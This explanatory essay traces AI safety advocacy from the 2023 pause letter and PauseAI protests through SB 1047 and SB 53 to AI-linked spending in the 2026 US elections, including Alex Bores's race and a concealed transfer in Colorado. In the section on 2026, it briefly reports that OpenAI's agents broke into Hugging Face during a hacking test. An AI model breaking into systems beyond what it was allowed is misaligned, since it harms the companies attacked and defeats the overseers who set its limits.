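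Grace also objected to describing a call for slower progress as a betrayal of friends in the industry. She wrote that AI researchers might well react badly, but that this would make the call risky rather than wrong. If the safety community had to protect its friendships, she argued, plenty of other people could do the campaigning.

According to *The AGI awakeness valley of doom*, a later EA Forum post, the idea of slowing AI has become far more popular in the community since her essay. The essay probably helped, but OpenAI had released ChatGPT three weeks earlier, and many readers would have become more worried even without the essay.

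### From an open letter to a protest

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Business Insider counted 1,125 signatures a week later, including those of Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. About 30,000 people eventually signed.

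Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article for TIME magazine, Yudkowsky (2023) demanded an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. He wrote that governments should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike, even at the risk of war. Shortly before, he had been very pessimistic about AI policy achieving anything, according to *Our current big stupid*, a LessWrong post that urges members to plan for the day when 40% of the world shares their fears.

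A reporter asked about Yudkowsky's article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* at a White House press briefing. Readers on the EA Forum were divided. One was pleased that the warning had got so far. Another was alarmed that a prominent member of the community wanted governments to commit to military strikes, possibly against nuclear powers, and thought people should be warier of crude calculations that seem to justify extreme acts. Yudkowsky was writing about states enforcing a treaty, not about private violence, but much of the discussion was about the airstrikes.

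That September the EA Forum held a week-long debate about a pause. Ben West announced it in *Debate series*, which credited the March letter with drawing attention to slowing AI as a strategy but doubted that it would succeed. One participant opposed public pressure, arguing that AI companies would put their effort into looking good instead of doing what was safe. The participant preferred a pause that would begin only if tests showed that a model had become dangerous.

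Holly Elmore argued for public campaigning in "The Case for AI Safety Advocacy to the Public". She distinguished the inside game, in which experts persuade powerful people privately, from the outside game, in which the public puts pressure on them. The movement was strong at the first and had barely tried the second, so she thought even inexperienced campaigners could add a good deal. She favoured an indefinite global pause, partly because ordinary people can easily understand it. Her post had 263 points on the list in the EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)*, slightly more than the debate's announcement. Three years earlier, members had voted a post about helping Democrats down to almost zero points. They evidently saw a difference between campaigning on a policy and campaigning for a party.

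Elmore, an evolutionary biologist by training, was already organising protests. On 29 September 2023 she led one outside Meta's offices in San Francisco against the company's practice of publishing its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Once people have downloaded the weights, the company can't take them back. jacobjacob was unsure what to think of protests but suspected they might be important, so he brought Elmore together with Rob Miles, who makes videos on AI safety and had joined the protest, for *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*. She organised a second protest before that autumn's AI summit in Britain, according to The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, and ran the American branch of PauseAI, a protest movement that the Dutch software developer Joep Meindertsma had founded earlier in 2023.

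### Did Yudkowsky contradict himself?

In 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky had co-founded to do technical research, made policy and communication its main work. Its leaders no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time and wanted to persuade the major powers to stop the development of the most advanced AI. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for the general public.

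Yudkowsky's campaign doesn't break the advice in "Politics is the Mind-Killer" about choosing examples and not insulting a party. It asks for a law that Republicans and Democrats can both support. He also followed some of his own advice about policy debates when he said that a ban might be worth a war, admitting a terrible downside that most advocates would have left out.

Public campaigning is harder to reconcile with Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that arguments are soldiers. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives its supporters a slogan and a side, and a supporter who finds a flaw in the book may hesitate to say so because it would help the AI companies. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay offers no remedy for this except courtesy towards opponents when the subject really is a live dispute.

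LessWrong's moderators have faced a version of this problem. In an exchange on *Eric Neyman's Shortform*, a member objected that promoting a particular thesis on the front page would compromise the site's neutrality. Someone replied that LessWrong had always promoted strongly opinionated posts, though they were also "kind of hesitant" about the promotion. A site can host both a campaign's authors and its best critics, but only if readers reward the critics too.

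### The fight over SB 1047

While MIRI was changing course, other safety groups tried to get a state law passed. In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, with the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm among its sponsors. The bill covered models that took more than $100 million and a very large amount of computing power to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut the models down. The state could have sued a company whose model caused, for instance, many deaths or $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure.

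OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill, as did the Democratic congresswoman Nancy Pelosi. Anthropic asked for changes and, after getting some of them, said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The legislature passed the bill in August by a large majority, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, when a smaller model used for a risky purpose could be just as dangerous.

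This defeat gave some support to both the old fear of crude regulation and the new case for campaigning. Newsom objected to the quality of the rule, and a group that had only talked privately to officials might have learned of his objection sooner. But private talks with the companies could hardly have overcome their opposition to being liable for disasters. A year later Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. After the veto, he had asked a group of academics to advise on AI, and their work shaped the new law. It is hard to divide the credit between the public fight, which may have brought the issue to the governor's attention, and the experts' quiet advice, which may have made an acceptable bill possible.

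### Working inside or pressing from outside

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defended the insiders in an August 2025 LessWrong post called "An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate". He used "moderates" to mean people like himself, who look for modest precautions that AI companies might adopt. Radicals, such as PauseAI and MIRI, want burdensome restrictions on the whole industry. He thought that moderates reason better because of whom they talk to, though he did not argue about which side was right about AI. An engineer at an AI company will notice a mistake in an argument and stop listening, so a moderate has to know the latest evidence and admit what he doesn't know. Radicals mostly address politicians and the public, who know little about AI and have little time, so they spend their time thinking about what will catch people's attention.

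This is a better argument than the claim that politics drives people mad, because it identifies a cause that organisations could address. A campaign could pay knowledgeable opponents to review its claims before publication. Shlegeris also conceded that moderates can grow too friendly towards the companies they work with. An expert audience corrects errors about how a model works, but it may share a mistaken belief that the company should be building the model.

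Campaigners answer that good advice achieves little if companies can ignore it. The EA Forum post *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that most of the best safety practices are basic ideas that companies have long known about but don't adopt because of competitive pressure. It cites tentative estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, a colleague of Shlegeris at Redwood Research. He put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% in a world much like the present one, where perhaps ten people in each company try to implement safety measures, and at about 7% in a world with a slowdown and a strong, properly enforced international agreement.

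The difference is 38 percentage points. If technical work could cut the 45% to 43%, a campaign that made such an agreement about 5 percentage points more likely would do as much good (0.38 × 5 is roughly 2). Nobody knows the size of either effect, and a careless campaign could make an agreement less likely. Still, the calculation explains why someone can respect insiders' work and want much more money for campaigns.

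Jason Green-Lowe, who ran a small Washington lobbying group called the Center for AI Policy, made that case in a series of posts in 2025. He estimated that US AI governance had about three researchers for every advocate. He counted only people whose main job was governance research or advocacy, leaving out technical researchers, government employees and people who ran conferences or recruited for the field. He thought there should be more advocates than researchers. A few researchers can supply ideas to many advocates, but even an excellent proposal needs people to keep bringing it to legislators, because lobbyists for other causes are competing for their attention.

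Green-Lowe had an interest in the matter, since his organisation was running out of money and closed that year. The ratio is also weaker evidence than it seems. It leaves out people in other movements, such as trade unions and children's charities, who lobby for AI laws without belonging to AI safety. It counts how many people do each kind of work, but donors need to know what one more researcher or advocate would achieve. Adding advocates can also be riskier than adding researchers, because a clumsy lobbyist can turn a legislator against the cause, while a bad paper usually goes unread. Still, if research is valuable because it leads to better policy, a field with three researchers for every advocate needs to explain how officials will hear about that research.

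### Do radicals help or hurt moderates?

Many insiders worry that protesters will discredit them. Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank, and have asked whether it makes the rest look worse by association or more reasonable by comparison.

Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, reported in "Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions" (2022). Participants read about a moderate group and another group in the same movement, either animal rights or climate. The researchers varied whether the other group used radical tactics, such as damaging property, and whether it had a radical agenda, but kept the description of the moderate group the same.

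Participants supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics. The moderates seemed less radical by contrast, so participants identified with them more. A radical agenda on its own did not have this effect. Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff had found in 2020 that extreme protests reduce support for the movement that carries them out, so radicals may help their moderate allies while making themselves unpopular.

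Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. They surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil blocked London's orbital motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. The researchers couldn't randomly assign people to hear about the protests, so something else may explain part of the link.

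These experiments don't apply neatly to AI. PauseAI has a radical agenda but uses ordinary, legal tactics, and in the experiments the tactics were what mattered. Participants also compared two clearly separate groups, whereas a senator who can't tell PauseAI from Redwood Research, or either from effective altruism, may judge them all by whichever made the news. To find out whether the results hold for AI, researchers could describe a moderate AI bill to voters and randomly vary whether they also read about a peaceful protest for a global ban, a protest that blocks a company's entrance, or neither.

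The one serious act of violence associated with the cause came from outside the organisations. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. Transformer reported that people in AI safety also quickly condemned the attack, while many strangers on social media cheered. Transformer suggests that political organising gives angry people something better to do, and notes that decades of climate activism have not led to the violence against oil executives that one might have expected. Insiders could reply that frightening messages will reach unstable people however well a campaign is organised.

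### Whose concerns should a movement take up?

The protests have been small. In March 2026, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people gathered outside Anthropic's office for the Stop the AI Race protest, where Soares and Elmore both spoke. The protesters demanded that chief executives commit to pausing if every other company did. Meanwhile, an NBC News poll found that voters' net opinion of AI was worse than that of ICE, the unpopular US immigration enforcement agency.

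Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that extinction would never bring out a large crowd, and that campaigners should ally with people who are angry about jobs, surveillance, children's safety and data centres. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, fears that such a coalition would neglect the danger that matters most. Popular measures, such as a ban on new data centres, may do little to make AI safer. He thinks the field's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could lose both.

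Transformer cites a poll in which extinction ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. The result partly supports both McCoy and Leicht. McCoy can conclude that people worried about extinction need allies to be heard, and Leicht can conclude that those allies would outvote them.

The change of audience proved awkward for the Center for AI Safety. It hired John Sherman, a former television producer, as its director of public engagement, and parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the right reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down. His case fits Habryka's warning about exaggeration, but the organisation's quick response shows that a group can enforce limits on what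 its campaigners say.

### What changed in 2026

Public attention rose sharply after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter about the speed of AI development, came out the same month. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows these events closely and wants AI to slow down, considers Coxon's resignation a tipping point. Robert O'Callahan then left Google, where his team was working on chips to make AI faster and cheaper, because he thought AI was already advancing too quickly.

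Legislators began to take notice. Soares told the magazine *Intelligencer* that he used to struggle to get their attention. When he went to Washington that autumn to meet one member of Congress, at least six came through the room, asking how much time was left and what they should do. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI with witnesses from METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test AI models for dangerous abilities. A senator asked whether Congress should simply make it illegal for AI systems to improve themselves without limit.

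Zvi's most detailed account of the hearing comes from Tenobrus, a sympathetic viewer. He reported that senators of both parties already understood terms like "misalignment" and wanted new laws and stricter liability, though they did not necessarily talk about extinction. He also warned that this was only one hearing and involved a small part of Congress. Senators who choose to attend a hearing on rogue AI are likely to be more worried than their colleagues, and asking questions there does not mean they will pass a law.

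### Events or campaigning?

The timing suggests that events raised public attention more than campaigning did. The pollster David Shor found that the importance voters attached to AI rose as much in one week that autumn as in the whole previous year, which included most of the publicity for Yudkowsky and Soares's book and the demonstration at Anthropic. ChatGPT had a similar effect in 2022, when hardly anyone was campaigning.

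Campaigners seem to have had more influence over how people understood the events. Reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* convinced Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, of the danger, so he was ready to respond when the agents broke into Hugging Face. Without that preparation, legislators might have treated the attack as an ordinary security failure. According to Tenobrus, the senators at the hearing rejected that description.

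But the quiet strategy also deserves credit here. METR and Apollo Research could explain the attack because they had spent years testing models, often in cooperation with the companies. Both strategies may also have contributed to the resignations. Coxon's resignation attracted attention only because he had worked at Anthropic, and outside campaigners may persuade people inside a company to leave. Insiders who kept their jobs were less free to speak. When Palisade Research interviewed current and former laboratory employees about the risk of extinction, most participants had already left.

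To separate the causes, a researcher could compare members of Congress who had met campaigners or received the book before July 2026 with similar members who hadn't, and see who proposed or supported AI laws afterwards. Campaigners probably approached the members most likely to listen, so the comparison would need to account for earlier votes and statements. If the two groups behaved alike, the attack would explain most of the change.

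Voters may still not reward legislators who act on AI safety. In Shor's polling, 64% of respondents thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, yet AI ranked 22nd of 39 issues in importance, roughly level with crime.

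## What happened when AI safety money entered the 2026 US elections?

Two rival networks of political committees nevertheless tried to make AI an issue in the 2026 elections. One backed candidates who favoured light regulation, and the other backed those who favoured stricter rules. Effective altruists gave to the second network, but so did an AI company, its employees, a crypto billionaire and trade unions. Press reports often count all these donations together as "AI safety money".

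### Two networks with opposite aims

The super PAC Leading the Future launched in August 2025. Its largest donors were OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm, Andreessen Horowitz, has invested in OpenAI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026), the PAC planned to spend up to $125 million on candidates of either party who wanted a single national approach to AI regulation. That approach would override state laws like California's SB 53.

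Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a crypto-industry super PAC that had spent more than $40 million in 2024 to defeat Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio. Politicians whom Fairshake never targeted saw Brown lose and could conclude that opposing the industry might put their own seats at risk. The advertisements did not need to mention the industry. Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* pointed out that one of Leading the Future's first two advertisements, for a Republican in Texas, called him a "Trump Conservative" and never mentioned AI.

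Public First began a few months later to counter it. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), passes some of the money it raises to super PACs, including Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats and Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans. *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and complained that "vast resources" had gone to groups on the other side. Public First Action later said it had raised $80 million. Half of that came from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

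### Whose money was it?

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Anthropic's gifts to Public First were company money, given on the condition that they not be used on elections. Anthropic therefore did not pay for Public First's election advertisements. But the restriction matters less than it seems to, because a gift for other purposes can free up money for elections. Suppose a group has $30 million from individuals and needs $10 million of it for lobbying, which leaves $20 million for elections. If a company then gives it $10 million for lobbying only, the group can spend the whole $30 million on elections.

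AI workers also gave their own money directly to candidates. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted 302 such donations from Anthropic employees by the end of March 2026, worth more than $880,000. OpenAI employees had made 162, worth more than $300,000. The average Anthropic donor had given over $12,500, so the money came from only about 70 people. Their median gift was $3,500, the legal maximum for one election. Brendan Steinhauser, a political strategist who runs an AI safety advocacy group, said candidates prefer this hard money partly because a super PAC can embarrass the candidate it is trying to help.

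The third source is people who give as effective altruists, and it overlaps with the second. Employees of Coefficient Giving, Redwood Research and 80,000 Hours donated to the same candidates as Anthropic's staff. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic and is influential among effective altruists, gave more than $24,000 to campaigns and donated to Public First's super PACs. Nobody can tell from a federal filing whether an Anthropic researcher gave because of effective altruism, loyalty to the company or a personal view of the technology.

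Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a crypto investment fund and is active in New York's effective altruism community, gave to Democrats and Republicans who seemed open to taking AI risks seriously. He explained in *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) that he had watched the crypto industry frighten candidates into silence in 2024 and did not want AI companies to do the same. In mid-October, Curi reported that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the elections. That total includes donations like Eliosoff's as well as money from groups that have little to do with effective altruism.

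### The case for giving Alex Bores $7,000

Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman, was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to publish information about their safeguards and report safety incidents. On 20 October 2025, he entered the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. The district is so Democratic that the primary winner was almost certain to go to Congress. The same day, Eric Neyman, who had been writing about political donations for several years, urged people worried about AI to give Bores the legal maximum of $7,000.

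Neyman gave Bores a 20% chance of winning and estimated the effect of extra money in four steps:

1. Bores had a 1.6% chance of losing by fewer than 1,000 votes, out of about 90,000.
2. An extra vote would cost about $300 in advertising, so $300,000 would buy 1,000 votes and raise his chance of winning by 1.6 percentage points. That is about $190,000 per point.
3. A dollar on the first day was worth 2.5 times as much as a dollar in 2026, because a strong start attracts endorsements and discourages rivals. This lowered the price to about $75,000 per point.
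4. Successful fundraising might provoke Leading the Future to spend more against Bores, which made donations about 10% less effective. The final price was about $85,000 per point.

He thought there was about a 50% chance that the true price was between $40,000 and $170,000. The $300 figure was the weakest, and he admitted he had no good source for it.

He then estimated how much Bores's election would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe, meaning one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's future:

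reduction in risk = 5% × 10% × 2% × 2 = 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000

The 5% is the difference it would make if the US government's AI decisions were generally wise rather than generally unwise. Neyman attributed 10% of that difference to Congress and thought Bores would make Congress 2% better on AI. He doubled the result because Bores might later hold a more powerful post, such as a cabinet job.

Together, the two estimates imply that a gift of $7,000 on the first day would raise Bores's chance of winning by 0.08 percentage points and so reduce the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 6 million. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, the gift would save about 1,300 of them on average. Even if each of the three percentages in the formula were ten times too high, the gift would save 1.3 lives on average, at about $5,300 each, which is less than twice the $3,000 per life that Shulman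 had used for malaria nets in 2010.

The result would survive a thousandfold error, but the formula leaves out the possibility that Bores would make things worse. As with a vote, a donor who was only 55% sure that Bores's influence would be good would have to cut the expected benefit by nine-tenths. Polls and past elections provide some check on the cost of a percentage point, but there is no comparable check on the 5%, 10% and 2% figures.

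Neyman also weighed the risk to donors' careers. He multiplied the chance that a donor would seek a government job by the good they would do there, measured as a fraction of the good Bores would do in Congress. He thought a technical researcher with no record of donating to Democrats should give unless the product was greater than 2%. For a typical technical researcher, a 10% chance and a fraction of 3% give a product of 0.3%, so they should donate. For AI policy researchers he set the limit at 1%, and he advised a young analyst at a nonpartisan think tank not to donate.

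Flynn's donors had largely kept their doubts to themselves in 2022. To avoid a repeat, Neyman told readers he feared people would be slower to share arguments against donating than arguments for it, and he invited objections in public or by email. He warned that Bores would probably lose. He also apologised for asking readers to decide in a day, and advised anyone who could not assess the case in time to wait, although waiting would make their donation about 20% less effective.

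### The April update

In *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, Neyman (2026) raised his estimate of Bores's chance of winning to 30% but greatly reduced his estimate of what a donation could do. He now expected $3,500 to gain Bores about five votes, or $700 a vote, and to raise his chance of winning by a little over 0.01 percentage points. At that rate, one percentage point cost up to $350,000, about four times the price on the first day. By the time of the update, most endorsers had made up their minds, and Bores and the outside groups had raised so much that each further dollar achieved less.

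But Neyman thought a victory had become more valuable. He had expected Bores to say little about AI, since voters were not much interested in it. Then, in November, Leading the Future named Bores its main target, and Bores began to talk about AI constantly. Neyman's friends in Washington told him that advisers were warning members of Congress to avoid AI safety because they might be targeted too. A win for Bores would make that threat look empty, but if he lost, Leading the Future could claim the credit, even if he would have lost anyway.

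One reader noticed that a footnote in the update seemed to conflict with Neyman's October figures, and Neyman expanded the footnote to explain each change. Another reader proposed that Coefficient Giving should put $1 million into the race through Public First. This reader believed Coefficient Giving usually avoided candidates because supporting them could hurt the reputation of its other causes, and later became less sure the proposal was wise.

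### What each side spent

| Spender | Amount | Purpose | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | about $13.2 million | For Bores | Public First's donors |
| You Can Push Back | $3.3 million | For Bores | Crypto executive Chris Larsen |
| DREAM NYC | $2.5 million | For Bores | AI workers and people with links to EA and AI safety |
| Bores's own campaign | over $450,000 from this source | For Bores | Employees of AI companies |
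| Think Big | $8.1 million | Against Bores | Leading the Future's donors |
| Michael Bloomberg | at least $10 million | For Micah Lasher | His own fortune |

Most of the figures come from Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*, which puts super PAC spending for Bores at over $19 million. Other sources give lower numbers, mainly because they count different groups. Sledge found in federal records that the two networks, Leading the Future and Public First, together spent $21.3 million on the race. Subtracting Leading the Future's $8.1 million leaves $13.2 million for Public First, and adding Larsen's group and DREAM NYC brings the total for Bores to $19 million. AInauten's *Big tech spent millions on a single US congressional race*, a summary of a press report, gives just over $16 million, roughly the total without DREAM NYC.

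NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First alone spent $15 million on Bores. The article's total for the network came from Public First, which may have included costs it did not have to report as spending on a candidate.

Only about $3 million of the money for Bores came openly from AI workers and people with links to effective altruism. Some of them also gave to Public First, but Public First Action does not have to name its donors, so their full share is unknown.

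### Why did Bores lose?

On 23 June 2026 Lasher beat Bores by about 39% to 35%. Lasher had been the favourite throughout. He had endorsements from Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman and his mentor, and from Governor Kathy Hochul, for whom he had been policy director.

Leading the Future could present the result as a warning to other politicians, which Neyman thought was its purpose from the start. But its statement afterwards was subdued and did not mention Bores. In his victory speech, Lasher told the "two big AI companies" that "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". He also promised to support a national pause on building data centres. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) noted that he had co-sponsored the RAISE Act himself. The industry spent $8 million, but it is not clear that Lasher will be friendlier to it in Congress than Bores would have been.

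Lasher's views also reduce the value of a Bores win to Bores's donors, who should have counted only the good that Bores would do beyond what Lasher would do. That difference was real, because Bores had made AI his main subject and proposed independent safety tests of the most advanced models, but it was much smaller than the difference between Bores and an opponent of regulation.

Several journalists thought the attacks had helped Bores. Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, wrote in November that the super PAC had picked its first target "and missed", since Bores had not been close to the lead before the attacks. On the prediction market Kalshi, Bores's chance of winning rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race to 31% on the day before the vote. Lasher's chance also rose, from 61% to 68%, as the other candidates' combined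 chance fell from 29% to 1%. Bores still gained on Lasher, going from about one-sixth of Lasher's chance to almost half. The free publicity is a likely reason, though an unknown candidate who campaigns well for seven months can also rise without being attacked.

The money on Bores's side seems to have bought few votes. An independent poll in April had him losing by nine points, and he lost by four. With the 90,000 voters Neyman expected, that five-point improvement is 4,500 votes. If the super PACs' $19 million produced all of it, each vote cost over $4,000. The true cost could be lower, because some of the money offset the attacks and Bloomberg's spending, or higher, because Bores may have improved for other reasons. Either way, it was far more than the $700 a vote Neyman had estimated. His estimate was for hard money, and he considered super PAC spending much less effective than early donations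 to the campaign.

The support may also have done some harm. Fortune (2026) reported that another candidate, Jack Schlossberg, told Bores in a debate that he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". Bores replied that AI donors had pledged $10 million to stop him after he passed a strong safety law, and that people who wanted regulation had then come to his defence. Leading the Future claimed in its first advertisement against him that groups funded by Sam Bankman-Fried were backing him, which Popular Information judged inaccurate. Bores had received donations from people associated with effective altruism, and Bankman-Fried had funded effective altruist groups before his arrest.

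Both leading candidates supported AI regulation, so voters were not choosing for or against it. Transformer concluded that AI was not yet a winning issue among Democrats, and that opposing the industry does not necessarily ruin a candidate. The evidence for the second conclusion is stronger. Bores came within four points of a favourite backed by the party establishment and a billionaire, whereas Flynn, with a similar advantage in outside money, had lost by two to one. But Bores had won elections in Manhattan and passed laws in Albany, so he may have done better because he was a stronger candidate.

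### Two million dollars that voters did not hear about

Public First's spending in Colorado bears on Habryka's fear that campaigners would trade honesty for power. Manny Rutinel, a former state legislator who had sponsored Colorado's AI law, was running in the Democratic primary for the 8th congressional district. Like Public First, he had ties to effective altruism, and had long worked on animal welfare. Public First Action gave $2 million to Latino Victory Fund, a super PAC for mobilising Latino voters and electing Latino candidates. The fund spent $1 million on advertisements for Rutinel and $1 million on advertisements against his opponent, Shannon Bird.

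Neither group announced the transfer before the vote, and the fund did not have to report it to the FEC until several weeks later. Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC* revealed the transfer the day after Rutinel won. The advertisements appeared to focus on immigration, drug prices and voting rights. Someone who trusted them because they came from a Latino organisation could not have known that an AI safety group had supplied the money.

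Public First confirmed the payment and said that Latino Victory Fund had decided which advertisements to run and would presumably report the money on time. The arrangement was legal, and there were respectable reasons to choose the fund as a partner. About 40% of the district's population is Latino, the fund had endorsed Rutinel in October 2025, and such groups are often better at getting their supporters to vote.

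None of these reasons required Public First to stay silent. It had also supported Scott Wiener's campaign in California through another super PAC, and that support became public well before election day. The New York Times reported that House Majority PAC, the Democrats' main super PAC for House races, had discouraged the large AI groups from spending in Colorado. Public First may have kept quiet there because an announcement would have annoyed the party and given Bird something to attack, but this does not prove that was its motive.

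Public First supports politicians who want AI companies to disclose risks they would rather keep private, so it is fair to expect more openness from it than the law requires. It had no legal duty to speak, and no one has shown that it lied. Voters in Oregon had similarly learned only after Flynn's defeat that Protect Our Future had funded another group's canvassers. The concealment in Colorado may have gained little, because Rutinel had been the favourite on Kalshi since December.

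It would be unfair to blame effective altruists in general, since ordinary donors had no way of knowing about the transfer. A publication whose main donor is Coefficient Giving exposed it, which is some evidence that people with ties to the movement will still criticise their own side, though this happened only after the votes were in. As a simple precaution, Public First could publish every transfer above, say, $100,000 within two days, and its donors could insist on it.

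### Wiener and the Guardrails Alliance

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, entered the race for California's 11th district two days after Bores announced his campaign. Neyman considered him the next-best candidate to support. By the end of March, Anthropic employees had given Wiener more than $110,000, compared with $186,000 for Bores. Public First sent $3 million to a committee that supported Wiener, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, a summary of a TechCrunch report. Wiener led in early reports after the 3 November election and went on to win the seat.

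Wiener will be able to pursue in Congress much of what Bores's donors had hoped for. He was a well-known state senator in San Francisco, with far more experience than most first-time candidates for Congress, so his victory does not show that their money was decisive.

The Guardrails Alliance instead mostly attacked candidates whom the AI industry supported. Constantin (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance*, reported that it started in June 2026 as a $5 million super PAC of technology workers and unions. By October it had raised $11.7 million. Its executive director, Shaunna Thomas, wanted to defeat candidates who took the industry's money and to have other politicians understand why those candidates had lost.

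The alliance opposed Democrats as well as Republicans, and some Democrats warned that opposing Democrats could help elect Republicans less willing to regulate AI. It spent over $1 million against Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California. BOLD PAC, which had backed Flynn's opponent in 2022, defended Gomez's record on AI. Gomez lost in November to Angela Gonzalez-Torres, whom the alliance had supported with $300,000.

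*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) places the alliance among "AI Populists", who worry mainly about who controls AI, whereas Public First's supporters worry that AI could cause a catastrophe. The $48 million in Curi's report includes the alliance's money, so it overstates how much people who fear a catastrophe spent. The two groups can agree that an industry-backed candidate should lose, but they may disagree about what laws the winner should pass.

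### Party or money?

Democrats won by a landslide on 3 November, gaining more than 40 House seats. Leading the Future had spent mostly on safe seats, and 41 of its 48 congressional candidates won, with two races undecided at the time. Public First's record looks worse, at 10 of 17. But if Leading the Future's candidates had an average chance of winning of 85% before it gave them anything, we would expect 41 of them to win without its help.

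The contests Gage names leave out most of these safe seats, and they show how closely the results followed party:

| Backed by | Democrats who won | Republicans who won |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 |
| Leading the Future | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 |

In Florida's 25th district, the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, whom Leading the Future had supported in his primary, beat Scott Singer, a Republican supported by Public First. If voters had been rewarding candidates for their position on AI safety, we would expect Singer to have won. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported Fortune's tally of the closest contests, which also suggests that voters were not rewarding that position, since most of the Republicans supported by either network lost.

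Among competitive general-election races, Leading the Future spent the most on that of Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Press reports said two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting her, though Gage found only $3.2 million in federal records. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. WIRED found that the network had spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and had just over $20 million left. Greg Brockman had already withdrawn a planned second donation of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted. In October, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

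The totals for the whole election vary as much as those for Bores. Gage counted $72.3 million in federal records up to 6 November, of which $44.4 million came from super PACs on the side of safety and regulation. The writer Molly White's tracker had $79 million. NDTV Profit reported at least $54 million for Leading the Future and more than $63 million for Public First, but the Public First figure is the group's own. One reason a network's own total can be higher is that federal records of spending for or against candidates leave out transfers such as the one to Latino Victory Fund.

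All five candidates the Guardrails Alliance targeted in the general election lost. Four were Republicans in a bad year for Republicans, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave. Gomez's loss is harder to attribute to the wave, because he was a sitting Democrat and his party was winning almost everywhere. But he may have been vulnerable for reasons unrelated to AI, and his is only one race.

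Fairshake spent $40 million against Sherrod Brown in 2024, which made its reputation and inspired Leading the Future. When Brown ran for the Senate in Ohio again in 2026, the crypto industry spent $64 million against him, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. This time he won. His opponents and the issues had changed too, but the simplest explanation is that the national mood mattered more than the money in both years. If so, politicians had overestimated Fairshake, and they can also learn little from Bores's defeat about what happens to a candidate who offends the AI industry.

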